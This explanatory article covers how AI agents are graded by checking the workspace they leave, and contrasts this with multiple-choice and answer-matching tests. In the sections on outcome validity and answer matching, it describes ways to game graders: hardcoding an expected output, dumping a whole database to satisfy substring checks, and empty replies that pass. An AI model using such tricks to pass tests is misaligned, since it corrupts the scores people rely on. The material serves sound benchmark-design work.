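# Grading software agents by running tests on the workspace they leave behind

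## What an executable grader is and how a graded run works

An executable grader is a program that scores an AI agent by running checks on the files, databases or applications the agent worked on. Researchers and AI companies use these graders for tasks that require the agent to change something, such as repairing a program or rebooking a flight in an airline's database. The score depends on the state of the system at the end of the run, whereas most older tests of language models are scored by comparing the model's answer with the correct one.

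*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that works in a loop, in which it observes its surroundings, tracks the state of the task, decides, acts, and adjusts to the result. This definition excludes a chatbot answering a single question and a fixed script that carries on regardless of what happens. In the agents discussed here, a language model issues a command or a tool call (a request to another program, such as a database query), reads the result, and issues the next one.

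A model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to run its commands. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that surrounds a model with tools, memory, permission limits and the execution loop. The agent's workspace is whatever it can read and change through the harness, which may be a folder of files, a database, a whole desktop or a set of business applications.

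*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the workspace, which are easy to confuse. The harness formats what the model reads and determines which actions it may take. The workspace consists of the file system, processes, installed packages and permissions in which commands take effect. The distinction matters when a run fails, because the score is zero whether the model reasoned badly, the harness cut off a long error message before the model could read it, or the workspace lacked a package that the task needed.

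The last term is the final state, the condition of the workspace when the agent stops. Shen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Omni*, a benchmark (a standard set of graded tasks) for agents that operate desktops, phones and websites, put the principle of this kind of grading into one line:

R(τ) = g(s_T)

Here τ is the whole record of what the agent observed and did, s_T is the final state, and g is the grader for the task. The score R depends on τ only through its last state. Two agents that leave identical workspaces therefore get identical scores, even if one took ten steps and the other two hundred, or if only one of them found the repair by luck. An agent that deletes a file and restores it before stopping loses no points.

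### A sales report that counts orders twice

Suppose a workspace holds two files. The first, orders.csv, lists 200 orders at 50 dollars each, one per row, with an order number and an amount. Twelve of the rows are repeats: they carry the number of an order that already stands further up. The other file, report.py, is a short Python program that prints total sales:

```python
import csv

total = 0
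with open("orders.csv") as f:
    for row in csv.DictReader(f):
        total += int(row["amount"])
print(f"{total:,}")
```

It prints 10,000. The correct figure is 9,400, because only 188 of the orders are distinct and 188 × 50 = 9,400.

An examiner could turn this small fault into a multiple-choice question. The model would see the program, be told that the total comes out too high when orders repeat, and pick the faulty line from four lettered options. The correct answer is the line beginning "total +=", which adds every row, including repeats. The examiner would grade the answer by comparing the model's letter with the correct one.

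Or the examiner could give the model orders.csv and ask for the correct total. The model replies in its own words, and the marker checks whether the reply contains 9,400.

In the remaining form, the agent gets the workspace and must correct report.py so that it prints the right total for any file of this kind, and it must leave orders.csv unchanged. To tell whether the agent succeeded, someone has to run the repaired program and check the data file, rather than read a letter or number. An executable grader automates these checks.

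### A graded run from start to finish

A run begins with a fixed starting workspace. In OS-Omni, the software first restores a clean baseline for the platform, then writes the task's data, then opens and arranges the applications the agent will see. To restore the baseline, it returns a Linux machine to a stored snapshot, but for an iPhone it clones a simulator. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, starts from a shared snapshot and runs a short setup script on top, because storing a complete snapshot for every task would take up gigabytes each time. The sales report needs only an isolated machine with Python and fresh copies of the two files.

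The copies have to be fresh because anything an earlier run left behind changes the task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a study of agents on business platforms, resets the whole platform before each task. It also runs the checks once before the agent starts, to make sure that they don't pass when no work has been done. For the sales report, this means running the untouched program, getting 10,000, and confirming that the grader fails it.

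Next the agent receives its instructions in ordinary language, but normally not the checks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work, has four parts: the instruction, a container (a packaged, isolated environment) to work in, a suite of tests, and a reference solution showing one valid approach. The agent works from the instruction and the container, while the tests and the reference solution are for the people who build and run the grader.

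The harness then passes the instruction to the model, runs the command the model returns, sends back the output, and repeats. A competent agent on the sales report might list the folder, read report.py, and run it, getting 10,000. It might then count the distinct order numbers in orders.csv, find 188, edit the program to skip repeated order numbers, and run it again. The instruction doesn't include 188 or 9,400, so the agent has to find them in the workspace.

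An OS-Omni run ends when the agent declares the task done, declares that it has failed, or reaches a limit on steps or time. Xie and colleagues set the limit at 15 steps in their experiments. That would be tight today, since people needed 67.54 steps on average for an OS-Omni task. Declaring failure can earn full marks in OSWorld, because some of its tasks are infeasible and giving up is the correct response.

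The checks run after the agent has stopped. Sometimes the final state needs preparation first, such as saving an open document so that a script can read it. The grader then fetches the data it will check. OSWorld's 369 tasks required 134 evaluation functions, because a spreadsheet, a browser's cookies and a mail account each store their contents differently. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, the checks query a business database directly in some tasks and use the application's programming interface in others. For the sales report, two checks are a reasonable start. One runs report.py and compares its output with the correct total, and the other compares orders.csv with the original copy.

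The same before-and-after comparison can cover the whole workspace. A list of everything that changed during a run is called a state diff, and a grader can require that it contain the intended change and nothing else. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark that covers older office software, checks patient records this way. Its grader compares database snapshots from before and after the run, accepts only the intended changes to rows or fields, and ignores the agent's own report of success.

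The last step is recording the result. In the simplest scheme, a task scores 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark's headline figure is the share of tasks that scored 1. OS-Omni also stores failure messages, extracted values and step counts, which help people find out why a run failed. Pass-or-fail scoring becomes crude as tasks get longer, because an agent that misses one step at the end scores the same as an agent that did nothing. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) therefore gives partial credit, with an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. All the checkpoints apply to the final state, so the order of the agent's actions is still not graded.

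### From single functions to business software

Programmers routinely run code to see whether it works. This became common for evaluating language models because the earlier method, comparing the text of a generated program with that of a reference program, worked badly. Researchers checked for an exact match or used a similarity score such as BLEU, which came from machine translation and counts overlapping runs of words. But many different programs can do the same job. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) showed that incorrect programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. They wrote the HumanEval set by hand, with 164 small problems and an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem. A unit test calls a piece of code with a known input and checks the result. Their model Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one attempt each,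 and GPT-3 solved none.

HumanEval had almost no workspace, because the model wrote one function from a description that contained everything it needed. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, applied the same kind of test to whole repositories, the collections of files that make up a software project. They went through about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 in which a programmer had fixed a reported problem and contributed tests. The model gets the problem report and the repository, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce a change. The human fix typically changed about 33 lines.

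Two sets of tests decide the result. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix; every task has at least one. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after a correct fix, so they catch changes that repair one thing but break another. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes. When the benchmark appeared, Claude 2 solved 1.96 percent of the tasks. A retrieval program picked out some files, and the model wrote its change from those without running anything, so it was not yet working as an agent.

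Much of the work people do on computers leaves no program behind to test, so the next graders checked the state of applications. *WebArena* (2023) supplied self-hosted copies of common kinds of website, since live sites change their content and obstruct automated visitors. Its grader uses several methods, which *WebChoreArena* (2025) reuses and describes. For a question, it compares the agent's text with a reference answer. For a task that changes a site, it reads the relevant parts of the page afterwards. *OSWorld* applied the same approach to desktops a year after *WebArena*. People completed over 72 percent of its tasks, while the best model completed 12.24 percent.

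*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in customer service conversations. One language model plays the customer, and the agent under test handles the request using a shop's or an airline's database and a written policy. Conversations vary from run to run, so the grader ignores most of what the two parties write. A run passes only if the final database is identical to one prepared goal state and the agent's replies contain certain required facts, such as the amount of a refund. This works only because the builders wrote each customer's wishes so precisely that a single outcome is correct. They ran each retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. AppWorld, from the same year, grades its 750 tasks across nine everyday apps differently. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), its tests check that the agent completed the task and changed nothing it should have left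 alone.

Later benchmarks covered business software. WorkArena, which *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists among the main web benchmarks, tests agents in ServiceNow, a platform for company administration. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) spreads single tasks over several simulated applications, such as a customer database, an inbox and a calendar, and grades only whether the correct data ended up in the right systems.

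By late 2026, benchmarks of this kind account for many of the entries in the tables that AI companies publish with new models. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Terminal-Bench 4.0, OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench alongside question-answering tests such as GPQA Diamond, which consists of multiple-choice science questions. The model scores 96.0 percent on GPQA Diamond and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Scores on the newer benchmarks have changed quickly. The best models scored below 10 percent on AutomationBench in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 53.9 percent and Fable 5.2 at 51.4 percent. On OS-Omni, published in November, Claude Opus 5.5 completes 68.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 77.3 percent for people.

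SWE-bench has lost some of its standing. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the 500-task version vetted by software engineers, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the solutions in training. Some current graders also combine executable checks with language-model judges. In OSWorld 2.0, these judges supply 11.53 percent of the total score, mostly where a script cannot decide, such as whether an email suits its context.

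### What can go wrong between ability and score

People use benchmark scores to judge whether an agent has an ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that this depends on two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. When both hold, a pass shows that the agent has the ability, and a fail shows that it doesn't. The score may still look normal if either condition fails.

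Task validity can fail before any check runs. If the order numbers were removed from orders.csv, even a good programmer could not tell a repeated order from two customers who each spent 50 dollars. If a backup folder contained a corrected copy of report.py, an agent that cannot program at all could finish the job by copying it. Real benchmarks have similar problems. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that sends only empty replies passes 38 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because some customers ask for things the policy forbids and the correct result is an unchanged database.

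Outcome validity concerns the grader, and it can fail in two ways. One is a false rejection, in which the grader fails work that meets the instructions. Suppose the reference solution for the sales report used drop_duplicates, a function from a popular Python library, and the grader searches report.py for that name. An agent might instead write a program that keeps its own list of order numbers and skips any number already on it. The grader would fail this program, even though it prints 9,400 here and the right total for every other file of the same form.

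A false acceptance occurs when the grader passes work that does not meet the instructions. Suppose the grader runs report.py once, on the original orders.csv, and checks that it prints 9,400 and leaves orders.csv unchanged. An agent could pass both checks by replacing the whole program with a single line that prints "9,400", but that program would also print 9,400 for next month's sales, whatever the actual total.

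A check that prevents one error can cause the other. The search for drop_duplicates is clumsy, but it would have caught the one-line program, and a builder might well have added it for that reason. Running the repaired report on a second file with a different total would also catch that program, without restricting how the agent writes the repair.

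## What multiple-choice questions and answer matching measure

In the multiple-choice version of the sales-report question, the faulty line is already on the page and the model only has to tell it apart from three others. When the examiner asks for the correct total instead, the model has to come up with 9,400 itself. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, express this difference in set notation. Let Q be the question, R the model's response, and A_Q the set of all correct answers to Q. To grade a free answer is to decide whether

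R ∈ A_Q

For the sales total, A_Q contains "9,400", "$9400", "nine thousand four hundred dollars" and every sentence that gives this figure as the total. The set is too large to write out, so the grader needs a way to recognise its members. Comparing two strings would be enough only if A_Q had a single member.

Multiple choice avoids the problem by changing what the model receives. The examiner picks one correct answer, a, and shows it with Q and some wrong options from outside A_Q, called distractors. The response counts as correct only if it equals a. This makes grading trivial, but the model's task is now to distinguish a from the distractors. A model can sometimes do this when it could not have produced a, or even without reading Q.

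### Answering without the question

Chandak and colleagues tested how well a model could identify the correct answer from the options alone. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and tested it on questions it had not trained on. It scored 83 percent on TruthfulQA v2, which asks about common misconceptions and offers two options, so guessing would score 50 percent. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options, it scored 39 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

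MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional distractors to bring the number of options per question to ten, which lowered the chance level to 10 percent. The small model still scored 41 percent. Some of the cues are easy to spot once pointed out. In one chemistry question, nine options carry the unit J/K and the correct one is 0 with no unit. In a biology question, the correct option is much longer than the rest.

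These figures come from a model trained to exploit the options, so they don't show that ordinary models answer this way. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored 23 percent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchMarker* that answering correctly without the question can also be fairly harmless. If the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might choose the can because it is the only drink. It might instead infer that the question is probably about recycling, which uses the knowledge the question was meant to test. They count only the first method as a shortcut. They also found that the machine-written distractors in MMLU-Pro introduced new faults, including implausible options and questions with more than one correct answer.

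A model that sees both question and options has another advantage, because it can try each option in turn. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered freely. Calculating a slightly wrong answer and then choosing the nearest option accounted for only about 23 percent of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Multiple choice remained a good proxy for free answers when models had to reason before seeing the options.

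Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, keep the multiple-choice format but make elimination harder. They pool the options from several questions about the same text into one list and ask the model to assign an answer to each question. With five four-option questions, the chance of guessing all five correctly falls from about one in a thousand to about one in 1.9 million. A model that recognises the right answers should score just as well, so any drop in accuracy measures how much the model had gained by eliminating weak options. On QuALITY, a test of reading long passages, accuracy dropped 3 points for the strongest model and 24 for the weakest.

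Eltahir and colleagues added options, whereas Raman and colleagues removed them, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Raman and colleagues' finding that reasoning models gained most from the options. A model that checks each option against the question can do so with twenty options as well as with four, so pooling would probably reduce its accuracy only slightly. Eltahir and colleagues also ran their models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

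### Agreement with the correct result

How much this matters depends on how well a multiple-choice result predicts a free answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A program can check whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent, so they could grade the model's free answers reliably. They compared those grades with the results of several less expensive grading methods.

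They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance. If P_o is the share of cases in which two graders agree, and p and q are the shares that each marks as correct, then

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_e = ((p + q) / 2)² + (1 − (p + q) / 2)²

A π of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters because a useless grader can often agree with the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and a grader passes all 100. It is right 70 percent of the time, but with p = 0.7 and q = 1, P_e is 0.745 and π is −0.18.

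| How the result was obtained | Scott's π on MATH |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice, all options shown | 0.26 |
| Model says true or false to each option separately | 0.43 |
| Free answer, judged by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Free answer, matched to the reference by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Free answer, matched to the reference by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

The 0.26 means that choosing the right option was weak evidence that the same model could produce the answer, not that anyone misread the letters. In 85 percent of the disagreements, multiple choice gave credit where the free answer was wrong. The true-or-false variant put the model's accuracy at about 50 percent, close to the 52 percent from answer matching, but its π was only 0.43 because it often credited the model for different questions.

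The last three rows of the table show how much a reference answer helps. Without one, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 did worse than a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters. Matching is easier because the model only has to check whether two expressions mean the same thing, while judging an answer without a reference more or less requires solving the problem.

MATH is an easy case for matching because its answers are numbers or short formulas, so Chandak and colleagues also graded about 800 free answers by hand for each of MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent models given the reference answer agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. This result covers only questions that make sense without their options and have a single correct answer. Removing the others cut the question sets by more than half on average, and law, history and psychology lost the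 most in MMLU-Pro.

The change of format also changed the models' rankings. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably when they had to write their own answers, while small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. For the newer models that Eltahir and colleagues tested, pooling the options mostly preserved the rankings on text benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. On image and video benchmarks, the correlations were lower, at 0.65 to 0.82, and one model dropped from fourth place to last.

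### How answer matching goes wrong

Those results depend on a capable model doing the matching. Many agent benchmarks use simple string rules instead, at least for part of their tasks. WebArena, the benchmark of self-hosted websites, has three ways of checking a written answer, which *WebChoreArena* describes. The reply must equal the reference exactly, or it must contain the reference somewhere, or a language model must find the two equivalent in meaning. Applied to the sales total, with "9,400" as the reference, the two string rules give these results:

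| Reply | Exact match | Contains "9,400" | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total is 9,400. | fail | pass | yes |
| The total is $9400. | fail | fail | yes |
| The total is not 9,400. | fail | pass | no |
| It is either 10,000 or 9,400. | fail | pass | no |
| The total is 19,400. | fail | pass | no |

Exact matching rejects any reply that is worded differently from the reference. The containment rule tolerates extra words, so it also accepts a negated answer, a list of candidates, or a longer number that includes the right digits. An agent can deliberately exploit this. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that prints the whole database. It passed 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks. Most of the airline passes came from tasks that an empty reply also passes, but some of the others required text as short as "4", which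 a full printout is bound to contain and an agent could easily guess.

Better rules remove many of these errors. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, first ignores differences in capitals, accents, spacing and punctuation. It then matches only whole words, so "10" no longer matches "100", and it can list strings that a correct answer must not contain. Its number check treats "thirteen" and "13th" as the same value. These rules agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge in 99.87 percent of cases. The rules and the judge could still make the same mistakes, but for short factual answers a model judge seems to add little.

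A model that compares meanings makes mistakes too, though it should cope with rewording and negation. Zhu and colleagues describe a WebArena task that asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, a total of 53, and the model judge accepted the answer. The judge also accepted an empty reply to impossible requests, for which the correct answer is "N/A".

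The high agreement Chandak and colleagues measured doesn't rule out deliberate gaming either, because they did not test candidates that give vague answers or several answers at once to increase the chance of a match. Their instructions to the matcher allow a reply to contain more than the reference does, which may make such gaming possible.

### WebArena's errors and their repair

Zhu and colleagues estimate that these weaknesses caused WebArena to overstate agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percent. WebArena's grader also fails some successful runs. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT 5.5 in four configurations on 165 WebArena tasks and had people review every run that the original grader had failed. The review raised success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, and in one configuration the number of successes rose from 43 to 57.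 Some replies had the right content in the wrong format, and in other runs the grader had missed a correct change to the site. The reviewers did not recheck the runs that had passed, so their corrections could only raise the scores.

Different groups have tried to repair WebArena's grader. *Surfer 2* (2025), which describes an agent for websites and desktops, counts 176 tasks graded by the containment rule and only 45 graded by exact matching. The agent's developers corrected 71 faulty task labels and replaced the string rules with a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges.

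*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and replaced containment checks with comparisons suited to the type of value expected, such as a date or an amount of money. On the agent tested, this reduced false rejections by about 11 percent. It also removed the model judge. The agent now returns a structured record of what kind of task it performed, whether it succeeded, and what data it found. An impossible request requires a specific error code, so an empty reply no longer passes. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* documentation, the original grader could pass an agent that opened the right page but never reported the data the user had asked for, whereas the new grader fails that agent.

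Some of the trouble came from ambiguous questions. One task asks for the "full address" of every US airport near Niagara Falls, and agents interpreted this in different ways. The solution, shown in ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* release notes, is to tell the agent to give the name, state and zip code in separate fields.

The repaired version of WebArena addresses both causes of the overestimate that Zhu and colleagues identified, but the original remains in use, as Gan and colleagues' October 2026 audit shows. In the same month, *Web$hell* (2026) reported results from the repaired grader on 789 of the tasks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), from November, combines the revised instructions with some of the old checks, because its agents work without a browser and the new grader checks for particular browser requests. It also leaves out some tasks whose instructions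 or reference answers its developers still considered unusable. Readers therefore need to know the version and the grader to interpret a WebArena score.

### What speaks for asking questions

Despite these faults, questions are by far the cheapest way to test a model on many subjects. MMLU has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, and one line of code can grade them all. OSWorld, by contrast, needed a new evaluation function for every few tasks. When Chandak and colleagues added up the costs for 17 models, answer matching cost about the same as multiple choice or less with most matchers, because the models wrote longer replies when they were given options. If the answer they had worked out was not among the options, they often started again or went through the list one by one.

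Grading a multiple-choice letter also gives the same result every time. A model used as a matcher can come close if the examiner fixes its version and turns off random sampling. Chandak and colleagues found that model rankings hardly changed when they switched between three matchers. They still suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, because a model that does well only under a language-model matcher may be exploiting the matcher's flaws.

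Questions are also good at isolating knowledge and inference. If the examiner pastes all 200 order rows into the prompt and asks for the total, a wrong answer means the model drew the wrong conclusion from the facts, not that a Python package was missing, the agent never opened a file, or the harness cut off the output. This works only if the answer depends on the facts supplied, which an examiner can check by removing them. Eltahir and colleagues did so with RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams. Without the passages, models kept 57 percent of their multiple-choice accuracy, so a good part of a RACE score comes from guessing, prior knowledge or the wording of the options.

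### A correct total and a broken program

Suppose the examiner gives an agent the sales workspace and asks for total sales with each order counted once. The agent writes a throwaway script that skips repeated order numbers, runs it, and replies "9,400". The answer is correct, and exact matching, containment and a model matcher all accept it. The agent may also say that the fault is in the line beginning "total +=", which would earn the mark on the multiple-choice version too.

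But it has not changed report.py, so the next person who runs the program will get 10,000. Another agent might fix the program and reply only "Done". Answer matching would fail that agent because its reply contains no total.

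## What acting in a workspace tests beyond answering

An agent can fail the sales-report task in several ways. It might print the first twenty rows of orders.csv, see no repeated order number, and conclude that the program is fine, missing the twelve repeated rows further down. Another agent might find those rows but change report.py to skip any row whose amount has already appeared. Because every order costs 50 dollars, the program would then print 50. A third agent might write a correct repair in a scratch copy and leave the original unchanged.

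An executable grader gives all three agents a zero. The agent whose program prints 50 failed at reasoning, which here means drawing the right conclusion from information already supplied. The other two failed at grounding, which here means finding the relevant facts in the workspace and using them to act on the right objects. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since trusting twenty rows out of 200 could also be called poor reasoning.

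A workspace task requires a model to find the relevant facts and reason about them, while a question that includes all those facts tests mostly reasoning. Giving the same model the same material in both forms should therefore show how much difficulty the workspace adds.

### The same hundred cases, judged and carried out

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) made this comparison with SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 simulated cases from areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In a typical case, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before issuing the refund, the agent has to identify the charge, confirm that it is a duplicate, and check that the refund conditions are met.

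The matched comparison ran 100 cases, each calling for exactly one action, in two forms. In the static form, the model received all the evidence and a proposed action, and judged whether the action was permitted. In the interactive form, the agent received only the task and a set of tools, and had to gather the evidence, work out the action and submit it. In the table below, Inspect is a general-purpose harness, and ZCode is the harness associated with the GLM models.

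| Model and harness | Judged the supplied action correctly | Completed the case interactively | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Inspect | 95% | 52% | 43 (32 to 54) |
| GLM-5.2, Inspect | 97% | 28% | 69 (59 to 78) |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 99% | 33% | 66 (56 to 75) |

Both forms use the same cases, so the gap can't come from harder cases in the interactive form. But the two forms differ in ways other than whether the agent has to search.

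Every proposed action in the static form was valid, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100 percent. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each configuration 24 more proposals, each with a wrong detail, and all three configurations rejected all 24. This rules out blanket approval, but it is weaker evidence that the configurations can make harder judgments, such as noticing that a necessary record is missing.

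Part of the gap also comes from the interactive score's unusually strict standard, which most executable graders don't apply. A run counts as a success only if the agent established every required fact before it acted, and half of the single-action cases require six or more look-ups. An agent with an independent 90 percent chance of making each of six look-ups makes all six only 53 percent of the time. If it skips one but still refunds the right charge, SafeActBench fails the run, whereas a grader that checks only the final state would pass it.

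The strictness doesn't seem to come from a faulty evaluator. When human reviewers judged 300 actions from real runs, they disagreed with it on five.

### Where the runs broke down

The main experiment covered five models in two harnesses each. In the single-action cases, 37 to 67 percent of the runs that attempted an action did so before gathering all the evidence. Once the evidence was complete, agents rarely had difficulty submitting the right action. They succeeded in 93 to 100 percent of these runs in nine configurations and 83 percent in the tenth. This comparison probably overstates the agents' ability a little, since the runs that gathered all the evidence may have been on the easier cases.

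In another group of cases, the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing. In 22 to 63 percent of runs on these cases, the agent stopped without acting but hadn't finished investigating. A grader that checks only the final state would pass all of these runs because the workspace is unchanged. The agent that sends empty replies passes many of τ-bench's airline tasks for the same reason.

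Agents also failed in other ways on longer workflows. Some tried a step before its requirements were met, and others carried out only part of the workflow. GLM-5.2 in ZCode ran into a missing requirement in 80 percent of its runs on linear workflows, where each action depends on the one before.

The harness affected how the model failed. With GLM-5.2 in ZCode, 66 percent of the single-action runs failed because the model acted too early and 1 percent because it never acted. In Inspect, 29 percent failed by acting too early and 37 percent by never acting. The overall failure rate was nearly the same in both harnesses, so the two scores alone would not have shown this difference.

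### A smaller gap when the action is supplied

Because the proposed actions had all been valid, Lin and colleagues ran another comparison. They made three versions of 33 of the single-action tasks. The correct response was to allow the action in the version with a valid proposal, block it in the version with a plausible but wrong detail, and defer in the version with a decisive record withheld. A model that always allowed the action would score 33.3 percent.

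This time both sides received the proposed action. The static side also received the evidence, while the interactive side had to retrieve it. The score was the share of correct decisions.

The static form's lead over the interactive form shrank to 5.1 points for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and to 13.1 points for GLM-5.2 in ZCode. GLM-5.2 in Inspect did better on the interactive form, scoring 83.8 percent against 73.7 percent on the static form. Formatting explains some of this reversal, because 23 of its static answers were invalid, compared with one interactive answer. Claude Opus 5 in Inspect had more invalid answers on the interactive form than on the static form, and scored 22.2 points higher on the static form. Infrastructure failures also eliminated 194 of the experiment's 1,980 runs, which left almost no usable Qwen comparisons.

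For most configurations, then, having to retrieve evidence about a named action lowered accuracy only moderately. Much of the original gap of 43 to 69 points must have come from constructing the action and from the rule that the agent have every required fact first. A supplied action also helps with the search. An agent given a proposal to refund $49.99 on a particular charge knows which charge to look up and which amount to check. In the original interactive cases, the agent had to work out what it needed to know.

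The large gap is therefore a poor estimate of grounding alone. The static question presented the relevant records, already selected, in one place and suggested what to do about them. The gap measures the effect of losing all of that help.

### Facts never looked up and facts not used

Failed runs show the causes more directly. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sampled 30 failures by a GPT-5-mini agent on AppWorld, a benchmark with everyday apps, and 30 on ALFWorld, a benchmark that simulates a household in text. For each failed write (a write is an action that changes the environment), they checked whether the information it required was already in the agent's context, the text the model can read at that moment.

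| Cause of the failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never obtained the information | 11 | 8 |
| The agent had the information and acted against it | 10 | 20 |
| Other | 9 | 2 |

One AppWorld task asked the agent to delete a payment card across all apps. The agent deleted it in one app and assumed that no other app stored it. In other runs, the agent found the right document but didn't read it, and wrote code for a format it had guessed.

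The failures in the table's middle row tended to involve information that had arrived many steps earlier or was in a long response full of irrelevant fields. These failures are hard to label because the model had the facts, which suggests a reasoning failure, but it also had to pick them out of a long record of its own work, which a well-written exam question doesn't require.

The counts are rough. With 11 cases out of 30, for example, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 54 percent. A language model sorted the AppWorld failures and a string-matching script sorted the ALFWorld ones, so the difference between the columns may come partly from the sorting methods.

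Jiang and colleagues then tried a remedy, a separate grounding agent that paused the main agent before every write, looked up missing facts, and brought back earlier ones that the proposed write contradicted. On AppWorld's harder test set, the share of tasks GPT-5-mini completed rose from 42.0 to 62.6 percent. Evidently, the same model could avoid many of the failures if it had the right facts when it needed them. The improvement can't be credited entirely to grounding, though, because the extra agent also checks the proposed action against the task, which takes reasoning.

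Agents can also look for the information they need, fail to get it, and act anyway. In 43 of the SafeActBench cases, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable and ran three configurations. Without that record, the agents should not have acted, but they did in 47 to 54 percent of completed runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where the agent acted, it had called the tool that should have supplied the record.

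The researchers next gave the agents the relevant tool responses, with the record still missing, so the agents had little searching left to do. They still acted in 13 to 18 of the 43 cases. These remaining cases look like failures of reasoning, in which the agents treated a missing record as permission. Oddly, they acted less often, in 6 to 10 cases, when the requester claimed that the record had been checked and was satisfactory. Perhaps the claim made them notice that it was missing.

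### Right about the facts, wrong about the action

Researchers can test how well an agent reads a situation separately from how well it decides what to do, by stopping its run at one point and asking about each. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) did this in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* at 19,663 points in simulated households, text games, customer service and other settings. At each point, they gave the model the goal, the history so far and all permissible next actions, and asked it to choose one. In separate requests, they asked factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying.

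One study compared seventeen fast systems with the reasoning model GPT-6.1. Most of the fast systems were designed to select an option in a single pass without writing out their reasoning. The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73 to 85 percent of the cases where they took a wrong action.

Most factual answers were right, so misreading could make wrong actions considerably more likely and still account for only a minority of them. This was the case for JEV, one of the six, which answered all the factual questions correctly in 83 percent of situations. JEV chose a wrong action 21 percent of the time when it had all the facts right and 38 percent of the time when it had at least one wrong. If reading had no bearing on acting, about 83 percent of its wrong actions would have come when it had all the facts right, but the actual figure was 73 percent.

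Some actions marked wrong were as good as the listed answer. The researchers searched ahead exhaustively in the simulators and found that this was true of 34 percent of GPT-6.1's supposed errors after correct reading in ALFWorld, and 96 percent in TextWorld, a set of text-based cooking games.

A further difficulty is that correct factual answers point to a bad decision only if those facts settle what to do. Li, Krishnan and Padman give a test for this. Let G(s) be the set of correct actions in situation s, and let S be a group of situations in which all the factual questions have the same correct answers. The questions are sufficient for that group if at least one action is correct in every situation in it:

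⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all s in S

Suppose two workspaces each contain an orders.csv in which twelve rows repeat an earlier order number. In the first, a repeated number always means a duplicate. In the second, numbers restart each January, so the program must also compare the year to identify duplicates. No single repair is right for both workspaces, and an agent could correctly tell an examiner that there are twelve such rows without knowing which repair to make.

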